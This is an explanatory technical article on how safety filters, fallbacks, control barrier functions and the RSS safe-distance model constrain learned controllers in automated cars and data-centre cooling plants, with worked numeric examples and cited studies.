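# Safety limits and fallback systems around AI controllers in vehicles and buildings

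## What a fallback around a learned controller consists of

A learned controller is a control program, usually a neural network, that is trained on data rather than built from rules written by an engineer. Some of these controllers drive cars, and others set the temperatures and pump speeds of cooling plants. Engineers usually surround them with simpler parts that limit the commands, monitor the results and switch to a fallback when the learned controller fails. The fallback is a human driver, a simpler controller or a move to a safe stop.

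Cars and cooling plants are both controlled through feedback. Sensors measure the state of the physical system, the controller turns the measurements into a command, and an actuator such as a brake or a valve carries it out. The sensors then measure the physical response, and the cycle repeats. A thermostat is the simplest case, with one measurement and one rule (turn on the heating below 20°C). An engineer with a rough model of the room can work out how far the temperature can stray.

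A neural network in the same position allows no such calculation. Its input may be a camera image, and even for small grey images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels, the number of possible inputs has more than 24,000 digits. Tests cover almost none of them. Often there is also no exact specification to test against, since nobody has defined a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that formal verification (a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) runs into severe problems of scale and specification when engineers apply it directly to large neural networks. They add that a model's good benchmark scores do not establish that the whole vehicle behaves correctly, or fails safely in conditions unlike the training data. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) point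 out in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that learned components are also retrained too often for anyone to recertify the full control loop each time.

So engineers instead verify the simpler parts around the network, such as a braking routine or a ceiling on water temperature, which are small enough to analyse completely. If the safety argument rests only on these parts, a developer can retrain or replace the network without redoing the argument. The Simplex architecture, which predates today's networks, set the pattern by pairing an unverified controller with a simpler certified one. By 2018 Google had a related arrangement around the learned controller of its data centre cooling, described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018).

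### The four parts

In control engineering, a safety filter is a component that changes a proposed command only as much as needed to keep the system within safe conditions. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) and *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) both divide it into a monitor, a fallback and a rule for intervening. In practice, there is usually also a simple limit on the commands themselves. Two examples with invented figures show what each part does. In the first, a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stalled van. In the second, a cooling plant sends chilled water to a server hall, and its learned controller picks a new water temperature every five minutes.

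The limit on commands, or output bound, keeps any command outside a set range from reaching the actuator. For the car, it might cap acceleration at 2 metres per second squared and limit how fast the steering can turn at high speed. For the plant, it might hold the water between 7°C and 15°C. Checking a command against the bounds is easy and takes little computation, and it rules out the most extreme errors, but not an ordinary command at the wrong moment. "Hold the present speed" is well within the car's bounds, but if the van is 80 metres away, it leads to a collision four seconds later. Water at 15°C may suit a quiet night but be far too warm an hour later, when the servers take on a heavy job.

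Catching errors of that kind requires a monitor, which compares the current state with what the fallback would need. At 20 metres per second, firm braking at 6 metres per second squared stops the car in about 33 metres. Half a second of delay adds another 10, so the car needs 43 metres and currently has 37 to spare. The base filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) also tracks the distance that would be left if the car began braking now. In the server hall, the margin is measured in minutes. If the air entering the racks is at 24°C, the limit is 27°C and the temperature is rising by half a degree a minute, there are six minutes left. If the backup needs four of them to bring another chiller into service, the margin is two minutes. The margin can run out well before any harm occurs. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second can no longer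 stop in time once it is 40 metres from the van.

A switching rule sets how the system responds to the monitor's reading. Most existing filters are binary, according to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, and researchers have given switching rules much less attention than the other parts. The car might brake once the margin falls below five metres. A gentler design, which *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* takes as its starting point, blends the learned command with a braking command at a fixed ratio below the threshold. The plant has more time to respond, so its rule might require two bad readings in a row before the handover and an operator's approval before the learned controller returns, which keeps control from flipping back and forth. A rule can also respond to a fault rather than a shrinking margin. In their review *Contingency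 Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that designers mostly handle internal faults, such as a dead sensor, reactively, by detecting the fault and then starting a prepared response. Designers increasingly plan ahead for the uncertain behaviour of other road users, so that the vehicle has a way out whichever way another driver turns.

The last part is the fallback itself. In the car it may be a routine that brakes in a straight line, or a person who takes the wheel. In the plant it is usually the building management system, the local computers that ran the equipment by fixed rules before anyone installed a learned controller and still can. The fallback must work from every state in which the switching rule might activate it, but it doesn't need to do the job well. Braking can serve as a fallback even though it stops the car before it reaches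 its destination, and so can fixed rules, even though they use more electricity than a well-tuned network.

Suppose the system starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe. When the learned controller proposes a command, the monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards. If it could, the command goes through, and the system is again in a state the fallback can handle. If not, the fallback takes over immediately, from a state in which it is known to work. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* formally states the condition the monitor checks, without referring to the inner workings of the network. The safety argument does have other requirements, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, lists up-to-date estimates of the state with justified error bounds, corrective actions that are really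 available, and a further fallback for when the filter's own calculation fails.

Wan and colleagues add two conditions that a design can violate by accident. The learned controller must have no other route to the actuators, and the check must be reliable across the whole set of candidate commands, because many planners propose another command when one is rejected. If a check wrongly admits an unsafe command 5% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that at least one of ten unsafe candidates gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty candidates, it is 92%. The probability stays at 5% if the check makes the same error on every candidate, but a designer can seldom count on that. Wan and colleagues' solution is to certify a whole set of commands at once and let the planner choose freely within it.

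### When commands stop arriving

A monitor and a backup controller are also computers, so they can lose power or a network connection. For that case, individual devices have a safety default, the setting they take when valid commands no longer reach them. In a boiler, for example, an electric actuator holds the gas valve open against a spring. If the power or the signal fails, the spring shuts the valve and the burner goes out. *Physical AI* describes a similar safeguard in software, in which each batch of commands is valid for a limited period. The system withholds expired commands unless something revalidates them, and a fallback operates in the meantime. The acceptable period depends on the machine. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 20 metres during one second of stale commands, whereas a cooling plant can often hold its last good setting for several minutes.

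The right default also depends on what the device does. A spring that closes a gas valve removes a hazard, but the same spring on a server hall's chilled-water valve would cut off the cooling. An engineer may prefer a valve that springs open there.

A system that stops in a harmless state after a fault, like the gas valve, is fail-safe. A car in the middle lane of a motorway cannot reach such a state immediately. It would coast at speed with nobody steering if everything switched off, and braking to a halt would leave it in the path of traffic. To reach the shoulder, it must keep steering, braking and sensing for perhaps half a minute after the fault. A system that can keep working like this, at least for a while, is fail-operational. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) ties this requirement to situations where deactivating a system does not immediately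 produce a safe state. Designers then have to work to a fault-tolerant time interval, after which the failure becomes critical.

In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found that many papers on automated driving use these terms without defining them, and proposed stricter definitions. They define a fail-operational system as one that keeps at least its full specified performance after a fault, and a fail-degraded system as one that continues with less. Their example is electronic steering driven by two motors. When one motor develops a fault it goes slack, which is fail-safe behaviour for that motor. If the other motor can supply all the torque the car requires, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If it can supply only part of that torque, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. The labels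 also apply to particular faults. Steering that is fail-operational when one motor fails may not be when both fail, so the term means little until the designer lists the faults it covers.

### How the two domains differ

The most obvious difference is time. A fallback on the road has seconds at most, while temperatures in a building usually drift over minutes or hours. Server halls are an exception once cooling stops altogether. Upsite's *Understanding the Relationship between Uptime and IT Intake Temperatures*, a vendor's article, relays a study by Kishor Khankari in which cabinets with 2.5 kilowatts of equipment lasted 3 minutes 15 seconds after a cooling failure when the supply air was at 18°C, and only 1 minute 15 seconds at 24°C. Cabinets at 1.5 kilowatts lasted well over five minutes. In dense halls, according to TechTarget, there may be less than a minute for a manual response such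 as setting up portable fans. Recovery can take longer than that. In a restart sequence described in ES Magazine's *The heat is on but the CRACs are off*, chilled water at its design temperature reaches the computer-room air conditioners eight and a half minutes after the power fails. These figures come from different halls and describe a total loss of cooling. If only the learned controller fails, the chillers keep running at their last settings, which normally leaves more time. A design that relies on an operator walking to the plant room still needs a calculation for the particular hall.

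A harmless resting state is easier to find in an ordinary building than on a road. An office can go without heating for an hour without anyone being harmed. For an automated car, the nearest equivalent is the minimal risk condition, which SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Kröger and Brettin (2026) stress in *Automated vehicles* that this condition carries the least risk available in the circumstances and is not necessarily safe, since stopping in a live lane may be the best option available. The server hall is an intermediate case. Its safe condition is continued cooling at conservative settings, so the cooling plant has to be fail-operational, whereas the boiler next door can simply shut down. If cooling is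 lost for good, the operators can still power down the servers, though this causes an outage.

The domains also differ in who or what can take over. A cooling plant normally has a building management system on site that can fully replace the learned controller, and operators who know the equipment. A car may have a driver, but the driver may have been looking away for the past ten minutes. A driverless car has no driver to take over, though a person elsewhere can provide remote assistance. SAE International uses that term for information or advice, such as confirming that the object ahead is an empty bag, while the vehicle still does all of the driving.

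### Who must act at SAE Levels 2, 3 and 4

For cars, the standard terms for assigning this duty come from the taxonomy published by SAE International, an engineering society. The first is the operational design domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer has designed an automated driving feature to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather, time of day, or the presence of readable lane markings. One example in the standard is a feature for slow traffic on access-controlled motorways in fair weather. Leaving the domain calls for a fallback, just as a fault does. When heavy rain begins or the lane markings end or become unreadable, a person or another system has to take over, even if every component is working.

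SAE's levels of automation run from 0 to 5, and Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for fallbacks. At Level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver watches the road and supervises the system throughout, and must step in at once when needed, with or without a warning. At Level 3 the system does all the driving in the conditions it is designed for. The person may stop watching, but must stay ready to respond to a takeover request (SAE's "request to intervene") or an obvious failure such as a burst tyre. After the request a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds. At Level 4 the system performs the fallback itself and brings the car to a minimal risk condition if nobody takes over, so anyone inside is a passenger and may be asleep.

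Level 4 differs from Level 3 in that the manufacturer guarantees the car can perform the fallback itself everywhere in its domain. Some Level 3 cars can pull over by themselves when there is an empty shoulder alongside, but the manufacturer does not promise that they can do this throughout their domain, so the human is still the fallback in the remaining cases. If that person does not respond, the car may make a controlled stop in its own path, which SAE calls a failure mitigation strategy.

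The levels describe the roles a manufacturer has assigned, not how well anyone performs them. Under the standard, a driver who reads messages while a Level 2 system steers is still the one responsible for noticing a stalled van.

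## Limits on what the controller may command

The simplest output bound is a clamp, which replaces any command outside a fixed range with the nearest value inside it. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the ranges for one ventilation experiment. The learned controller could choose a supply-air temperature between 12.8°C and 32.2°C and an airflow of up to 0.28 cubic metres per second. From 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., the airflow had to be at least 0.09 cubic metres per second, so the controller could not save energy by cutting off the air during working hours.

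A rate limit caps how much a command may change in one step. If the water temperature may change by only 1°C every five minutes, a mistaken jump from 8°C to 15°C takes 35 minutes, which gives an operator time to notice. The limit also slows down correct commands. If a car travelling at 20 metres per second may increase its braking by only 2 metres per second squared each second, it covers 51 metres before its braking reaches 6 metres per second squared. Braking at that rate from the start would have stopped it in 33 metres. A designer may therefore limit how fast the brakes release but not how fast they are applied.

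Clamps and rate limits do not catch a series of commands that are each allowed but together lead to danger. Suppose a server hall is at 26°C with a limit of 27°C, and its fan is allowed to run at 30% to 100% speed. If the hall warms by 0.35°C per step with the fan at 45%, it passes the limit on the third step, although every command was within bounds. The temperature depends on all the earlier commands, so a limit on future temperature limits the whole sequence of commands.

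A clamp can catch some of these sequences if the system recalculates it at each step. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a heating valve that must keep to an energy budget whenever the grid operator asks for a reduction. The filter divides the remaining energy by the remaining time and lets the controller exceed that average by a tolerance, which shrinks as the period nears its end. If 6 kilowatt-hours remain for three hours, the average is 2 kilowatts, and a 20% tolerance allows 2.4. Heavy use early on lowers the later limits, so the total stays within the budget.

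The filter was tested in a simulation of one bedroom in a Swiss research building. The learned controller met all of the operator's requests with the filter but missed some without it, even though its training had penalised misses. Over a simulated month, the filter added 8% to energy use, 7% to cost and 3% to the degree-hours outside the comfort range. The guarantee covers only the energy budget. The filtered controller used about half the energy of a simple on-off thermostat but spent slightly more degree-hours outside the comfort range.

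### Projection onto the permitted commands

Jüni and colleagues' controller learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Developers often try to teach such a controller its limits by subtracting a penalty from the reward after each violation. The review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) points out that this gives no hard guarantee that the controller will stay within its limits at any particular step. One remedy the review lists is projection, which replaces a forbidden command with the nearest permitted one. If û is the proposed command and C the set of permitted commands, the projection is the u in C that minimises ‖u − û‖², the squared distance between them.

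Projection and clamping give the same result for a single command with a minimum and a maximum, but they can differ when commands share a limit. Suppose two pumps may together run at no more than 100 points, and the controller proposes 80 and 40. Clamping each pump at 50 gives 50 and 40, which leaves 10 points unused. Projection takes 10 points from each and gives 70 and 30, which uses the full allowance and stays closer to the proposal.

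The same calculation works for commands spread over time. *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (Chen, Donti and colleagues, 2021) describes an early test in a simulation of a 600-square-metre space at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, heated by warm water. Every 15 minutes, the neural network proposed water temperatures between 20°C and 65°C for the next three hours. A linear model predicted the room temperature, with a typical error of 0.14°C, and the projection changed the plan as little as possible to keep the room between 21.9°C and 25.5°C when occupied. The system applied the first command and then planned again.

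Chen and colleagues' main addition was to make the projection differentiable, so the training algorithm could calculate how a change in the network's proposal would change the corrected command. The network could then learn to save energy while accounting for the correction. They first trained it to imitate an ordinary proportional controller, which heats in proportion to the temperature error, and then ran it on Pittsburgh weather from January to March 2017 while it kept learning.

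| Controller | Heating demand (kW, as reported) | Mean predicted share of dissatisfied occupants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Existing proportional controller | 43,709 | 9.45% |
| Baseline proportional controller | 35,792 | 9.71% |
| Gnu-RL, an earlier learned controller | 34,687 | 9.56% |
| Projection, no further learning | 37,938 | 8.55% |
| Projection, learning that ignores it | 36,068 | 9.18% |
| Projection, learning through it | 33,271 | 9.68% |

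Learning through the projection cut demand by about 8% compared with learning that ignored it. The saving over Gnu-RL was only 4% (1,416 in the table's units), which is smaller than the ±1,862 variation across five runs, so that ranking is uncertain. It is clearer that the projection made the system preheat the room before people arrived, which the proportional controller it had imitated never did. On some cold mornings, three hours of full heating still left the room too cool.

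The test was a simulation, but Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a real home, where projection with an approximate linear model kept the temperature in range without any learning through the projection. Newer work has reduced the need for a model. Jüni and colleagues' filter, for example, needs only the energy used, the time left, the room temperature and the price. Such results are hard to compare. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* notes that studies report comfort in different ways, such as degrees from the setpoint or the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants.

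### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how quickly a system may use up its safety margin. The designer defines a quantity h that is positive inside the limits, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the server hall, h is 27°C minus the current temperature. At every step the filter requires

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The margin may then shrink by at most the fraction γ per step. If h starts positive, it is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value after k steps, so it never becomes negative. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, use the continuous-time form, in which the rate of change of h must be at least −α(h). The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h, so the closer the system is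 to the limit, the more slowly it may approach.

With the hall at 26°C, h is 1. If γ is 0.2, the next h must be at least 0.8, so the temperature may rise by at most 0.2°C. Suppose the rise per step is 0.8 − 0.01u, where u is the fan speed in percent. A proposed speed of 45 would raise the temperature by 0.35°C, which is too much. Keeping 0.8 − 0.01u ≤ 0.2 requires u ≥ 60, so the filter changes 45 to 60, the smallest correction that works. If the controller keeps proposing 45, the minimum speed rises to 64 at 26.2°C, then to 67.2, and approaches 80, the speed at which the temperature stops rising. With the clamp alone, the same proposals took the hall over the limit in three steps.

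A single function h can cover several limits. For a simulated building with two heated rooms, *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) uses the smaller of the two rooms' margins as h.

Some margins are not valid barrier functions. A car 30 metres from a stalled van still has a positive distance margin, but at 20 metres per second it needs 33 metres to stop. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that a geometric limit alone does not ensure that a command exists to prevent a later violation. They review filters that avoid this problem by starting from a known backup manoeuvre. Another solution is to build the braking distance into the barrier function h. For a truck following another vehicle, Alan and colleagues set h to the gap minus a minimum safe gap that depends on both vehicles' speeds. Their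 filter applies either the acceleration the cruise controller proposes or the highest acceleration the barrier condition allows, whichever is lower. In a simulation where the vehicle ahead braked hard, the filtered truck kept the safe gap, while the unfiltered truck came closer than that but did not crash.

### How the guarantee fails

When Alan and colleagues moved the filter to a real truck, the truck consistently failed to keep the safe gap. Every run replayed the same recorded braking of the lead vehicle, so the driver ahead was not the cause. The model assumed that the truck would deliver the commanded acceleration at once, but the engine and brakes lagged, and the actual acceleration differed from the command by up to about 4 metres per second squared. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) had already reported a similar failure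 in a detailed simulation, in which h became negative, although the truck did not crash.

The server hall shows how such an error builds up. Suppose the servers produce more heat than the model assumes, and the true rise is 1.0 − 0.01u. The filter still orders a fan speed of 60, so the hall warms by 0.4°C instead of 0.2°C. At each step the filter measures the new temperature and orders more cooling, but always 0.2°C too little. The hall passes 27°C on the fourth step and settles at 28°C with the fan at full speed. The final overshoot is the error per step divided by γ, here 0.2 / 0.2 = 1°C.

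Alan and colleagues apply input-to-state safety, a theory that describes how far a given disturbance can push a system past its limit. They redesigned the filter for an error of up to 4.5 metres per second squared by adding a term to the barrier condition that grows as the margin shrinks. The real truck then kept its safe gap. However, they estimated the worst error from their own test runs, and worn brakes or a wet road could produce a larger one. A bound derived from the physics is more reliable. In a second test, on a simulated power grid, Chen and colleagues knew the maximum error of their linear model and shrank the permitted set to allow for it. The controller met every voltage limit for 604,800 one-second steps.

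A correct model does not help when the actuator is saturated, meaning already at its maximum. If the temperature rise per step in the hall becomes 1.1 − 0.01u, the hall still warms by 0.1°C per step with the fan at 100%. Chen and colleagues saw the same problem on the cold mornings, and they suggest that a longer planning horizon could in principle have let the controller start the heating early enough.

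Limits can also conflict, leaving no permitted command. Suppose a noise rule caps the fan at 70%, but at 26.6°C the barrier condition requires 72%. A rate limit can cause the same problem if the filter needs 60% and the fan is at 45% and can move only 10 points per step. A clamp applied after the filter silently undoes the correction, so the filter has to include the clamps and rate limits in its own calculation. It still needs a rule for when there is no solution. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, test several fallback manoeuvres in parallel, since one that works on dry asphalt may fail after a sudden loss of grip. If none gives a usable command, their filter switches to a separate contingency control. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) searches for a certified command for a fixed number of steps and uses a learned fallback if it finds none.

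All these calculations rely on measurements. If the hall's sensor reads one degree low, the filter receives a reading of 25°C when the true temperature is 26°C, calculates a minimum fan speed of 40% and allows the proposed 45%. It will then keep the reading below 27°C while the true temperature approaches 28°C. In a car, the equivalent error may be a missing object, and a mathematically sound barrier function can still fail to protect the car if its cameras have missed a pedestrian. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle, predicts a clear path and has too little time to stop when the obstacle reappears. The guarantee given by Kim, Okamoto and colleagues holds only if the limits are perceived correctly, and their analysis does not cover the perception system.

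### Tight bounds and training with the filter

Engineers can allow for these errors by tightening the bounds, but this reduces performance. Google gave up some energy savings when it narrowed the operating range of its data centre controller. In the server hall, reducing γ from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the first minimum fan speed from 60% to 75%, which nearly doubles fan power because power increases roughly with the cube of speed. The smaller γ also protects poorly against a wrong model. With the same error of 0.2°C per step, the hall passes the limit on the fifth step instead of the fourth, but the final overshoot is 4°C instead of 1°C. An explicit allowance for the error works better. If the filter allows for 0.2°C more warming per step than predicted, it sets the fans to 80% at the start, and the temperature stays below the limit as long as the actual error is no larger than the allowance.

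Some of the loss comes from how the controller is trained. A controller trained without the filter may keep issuing forbidden commands that the filter then has to correct. This back-and-forth, called chattering, wastes energy and wears out actuators. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) compared adding the filter after training with using it during training, on a small drone following a figure of eight. When they trained with the filter, it corrected every command, the reward fell in proportion to the square of the correction's size, and each run began from a state the filter could keep safe.

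In simulation, the conventionally trained controller scored 222 out of 250 without the filter and 200 with it. A controller trained with the filter scored 214 with it in place, and its commands varied less than half as much. It broke the limits in 0.22% of training steps, compared with 83% for conventional training, but each step took five times as long to compute. On a real drone, training with the filter raised the score from 264 to 316 out of 375. A controller trained with a penalty for violations instead of the filter needed less computation, scored 312, and flew more smoothly.

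Training with the filter also makes the controller depend on it. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched the filter off, the controller's score fell from 214 to 31. Making the penalty for corrections ten times heavier kept the average score at 211 with or without the filter, but all the controllers then broke the limits at times. If a filter fails in service, the learned controller should hand over to the fallback, because without the filter it may behave worse than a controller trained without one.

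In theory, training a controller under a safety filter need not reduce its performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a controller which learns the best behaviour under a perfect filter, and then runs with the same filter, performs as well in the long run as the best possible safe controller. A perfect filter intervenes only when a command would take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. The proof does not cover overly cautious filters, and the paper advises developers to use the most permissive safe filter available. Few real systems have a perfect filter. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a neural network as the filter, states that its filter is an approximation and that the corresponding result does not guarantee the behaviour of the deployed controller.

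For a car or a cooling plant, the evidence favours training the controller with the filter when developers can simulate the two together. Adding the filter afterwards is still reasonable when the controller already exists or the filter rarely intervenes. The drone tests do not show how large the benefit would be in either setting.

Some developers use no filter and instead try to prove that the trained network itself respects the limits. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) calculates a bound on how sharply the network's output can change with its input, then uses that bound to show that temperatures in a simulated home stay within their limits. The certified controller had a margin of 2.003°C and reduced comfort violations by 67% compared with fixed rules. The reported 27.6% energy saving came from a different controller,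 which the certificate did not cover. Such a proof applies to one trained network, so developers have to repeat it after each retraining.

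## Safe distances and independent emergency braking

Engineers enforce a driving envelope by writing it as conditions that a short program can check with arithmetic. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) requires the distance to a collision, the time to a collision and the margin to the edge of the road to each stay above a minimum. The monitor predicts the car's state several steps ahead under the proposed command, and rejects the command if any of these values would fall below its minimum. In the paper's simulation, a check of this kind took less than a tenth of a millisecond per step. Such a check covers only the dangers its designer specified. When Tsai and Hariri sent faulty route commands, such as one that skipped a required checkpoint, the monitors that checked only driving safety detected none of the faults in 108 runs each.

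The minimum distance must depend on speed, as it did in Alan and colleagues' truck filter. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) derives this distance from explicit assumptions about how both vehicles behave.

### The RSS safe distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed RSS at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, as an alternative to proving safety by mileage. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), they estimate that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car's decisions cause no more than one fatality per billion hours, and any change to the planning software would restart the count.

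RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash and can make up for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway cannot stop one of them from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base this aim on the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They turn the principle into five rules, which cover following distance, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding a crash whenever the car can do so without causing another.

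The rule for following distance starts from a worst case. The car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind takes some time to respond and may even be accelerating during that time. It then brakes at a rate it can guarantee until it stops. The safe distance is the gap that just prevents a collision:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind, w the speed of the car ahead, ρ the response time and a the highest acceleration during that time. The car behind brakes at b or harder, and the car ahead at no more than B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The table gives each term for two cars at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared.

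| Term | Meaning | Response time 0.5 s | Response time 1.5 s |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| vρ | Travel at the original speed before braking | 15.00 m | 45.00 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra travel from accelerating | 0.38 m | 3.38 m |
| (v + aρ)² / 2b | Braking distance from the higher speed | 124.03 m | 148.78 m |
| − w² / 2B | Braking distance of the car ahead | −56.25 m | −56.25 m |
| d | Safe distance | 83.16 m | 140.91 m |

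One more second of response time adds 58 metres to the safe distance. The car covers 33 of them before it brakes, and it needs the other 25 because it starts braking at 34.5 metres per second instead of 31.5.

The formula compares only the two cars' stopping positions, which is enough because the car ahead brakes harder. After the two speeds become equal, the car ahead is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

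While the gap is larger than d, the learned controller is unrestricted. When the gap becomes too small, the car may still accelerate at up to a during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car may not set off while the gap is unsafe. Every dangerous situation therefore begins at a distance from which braking can still prevent a collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this to prove by induction that the car never hits the one in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, to confirm the result for motion along the lane. It also describes how to compile the model into Python code while keeping the proof valid.

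When several cars are nearby, the program calculates its own car's maximum permitted acceleration with respect to each one and applies the lowest value. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up for a vehicle approaching from behind. If it did, that requirement could conflict with the need to brake for the car in front, and the program would have to consider all the vehicles together.

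For cars that meet head-on, the safe distance is the sum of both stopping distances. Under RSS, the car travelling against the direction of its lane is expected to brake harder. If both cars are moving at 10 metres per second, respond in half a second, and brake at 3 and 4 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 49 metres.

### Wet roads and other drivers

The proof depends on accurate values for braking and response time. In the motorway example, raising the car's own guaranteed braking from 4 to 6 metres per second squared halves the safe distance to 42 metres. The car's manufacturer can test that value, but the braking of the car ahead is harder to know because its brakes and tyres cannot be inspected from the car behind.

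Suppose rain reduces the braking of both cars by a quarter, to 3 and 6 metres per second squared. The safe distance rises from 83 to 106 metres. If the program keeps its dry-road values, it still treats 83 metres as safe, and an emergency stop by the car ahead ends in a collision at almost 12 metres per second (42 km/h). Zheng and colleagues point out that a loss of grip changes what the car can do but does not necessarily change the definition of a safe state. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for different values on wet, icy or snowy roads, so the car must be able to recognise the surface reliably.

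The engineering association IEEE (2022) has standardised part of this problem in IEEE 2846, which it amended in 2025. For a set of traffic scenarios, the standard lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model must consider. A developer who uses RSS, for example, has to consider how hard the car ahead might brake. The assumptions concern motion, and according to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), the standard leaves regulators or manufacturers to refine them. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives methods for finding suitable values. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derives numerical limits from traffic data for four scenarios, but does not yet cover motorways, intersections or hidden road users.

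*Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) notes that IEEE 2846 has no procedure for assessing conformity, does not prescribe how the automated car must behave, and does not guarantee that two conforming vehicles are safe together. A mismatch in braking values is enough to cause a crash. In the motorway example, a car whose designer assumes that others brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared may follow at 64 metres, but it needs 83 metres if the car ahead can brake at 8 metres per second squared.

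### Objections to RSS and the replies

Cautious values can greatly reduce the amount of traffic a road carries. Under the most cautious assumption, that the car ahead might stop instantly, a car using RSS must stay 139 metres behind it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues agree that normal traffic could not flow under this assumption. Even with the 83-metre gap, a lane of 5-metre cars travelling at 30 metres per second carries only about 1,200 vehicles an hour, compared with about 2,200 if drivers keep a gap of 1.5 seconds.

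Defenders reply that RSS can permit ordinary driving if its values are sensible. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) endorses RSS because it does not try to prevent collisions for which another road user would be solely responsible. *Vision Zero* (2019) extends RSS to human-driven cars, as a system that brakes early when the gap becomes unsafe, and argues that this need not reduce traffic flow. The formula supports them on a dry road, where a lane carries about 2,300 vehicles an hour if an automated car responds in half a second and can guarantee braking of 6 metres per second squared. In rain, or with worn tyres, the same car would have to keep a longer gap.

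The guarantee fails if the assumed values are too optimistic, for example if the car ahead brakes harder than the assumed maximum, B. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this and want regulators to set the values, because the values determine what a driver, human or robotic, is allowed to assume about others. Regulated values would settle who is responsible after a crash and stop manufacturers from competing on shorter gaps, but they would not prevent a crash in which the car ahead brakes harder than the regulator assumed.

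Like a barrier function, RSS treats the measured positions and speeds as correct. If a sensor overestimates the speed of the car ahead by 2 metres per second in the motorway example, the calculated safe distance is about 8 metres too short. The IEEE standard explicitly excludes errors of perception and prediction from its scope. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose redundant sensing, in which at least two independent subsystems can detect any object. If each made a dangerous error in one hour out of 30,000, and the errors were unrelated, both would fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. They therefore expect about 100,000 hours of recorded driving to be enough to validate the sensing, instead of a billion. This lower figure depends on the errors being unrelated, which is difficult to establish because conditions such as fog can affect both subsystems at once.

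### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a separate function that brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. It usually detects obstacles with radar, a camera or both. A common trigger is the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stalled van 30 metres away has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds.

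AEB acts much later than RSS. Two cars travelling 10 metres apart at 30 metres per second have no closing speed, so the time to collision is infinite and AEB does not activate, although RSS would require a gap of 83 metres. AEB is therefore a last layer of protection and does not replace a safe following distance.

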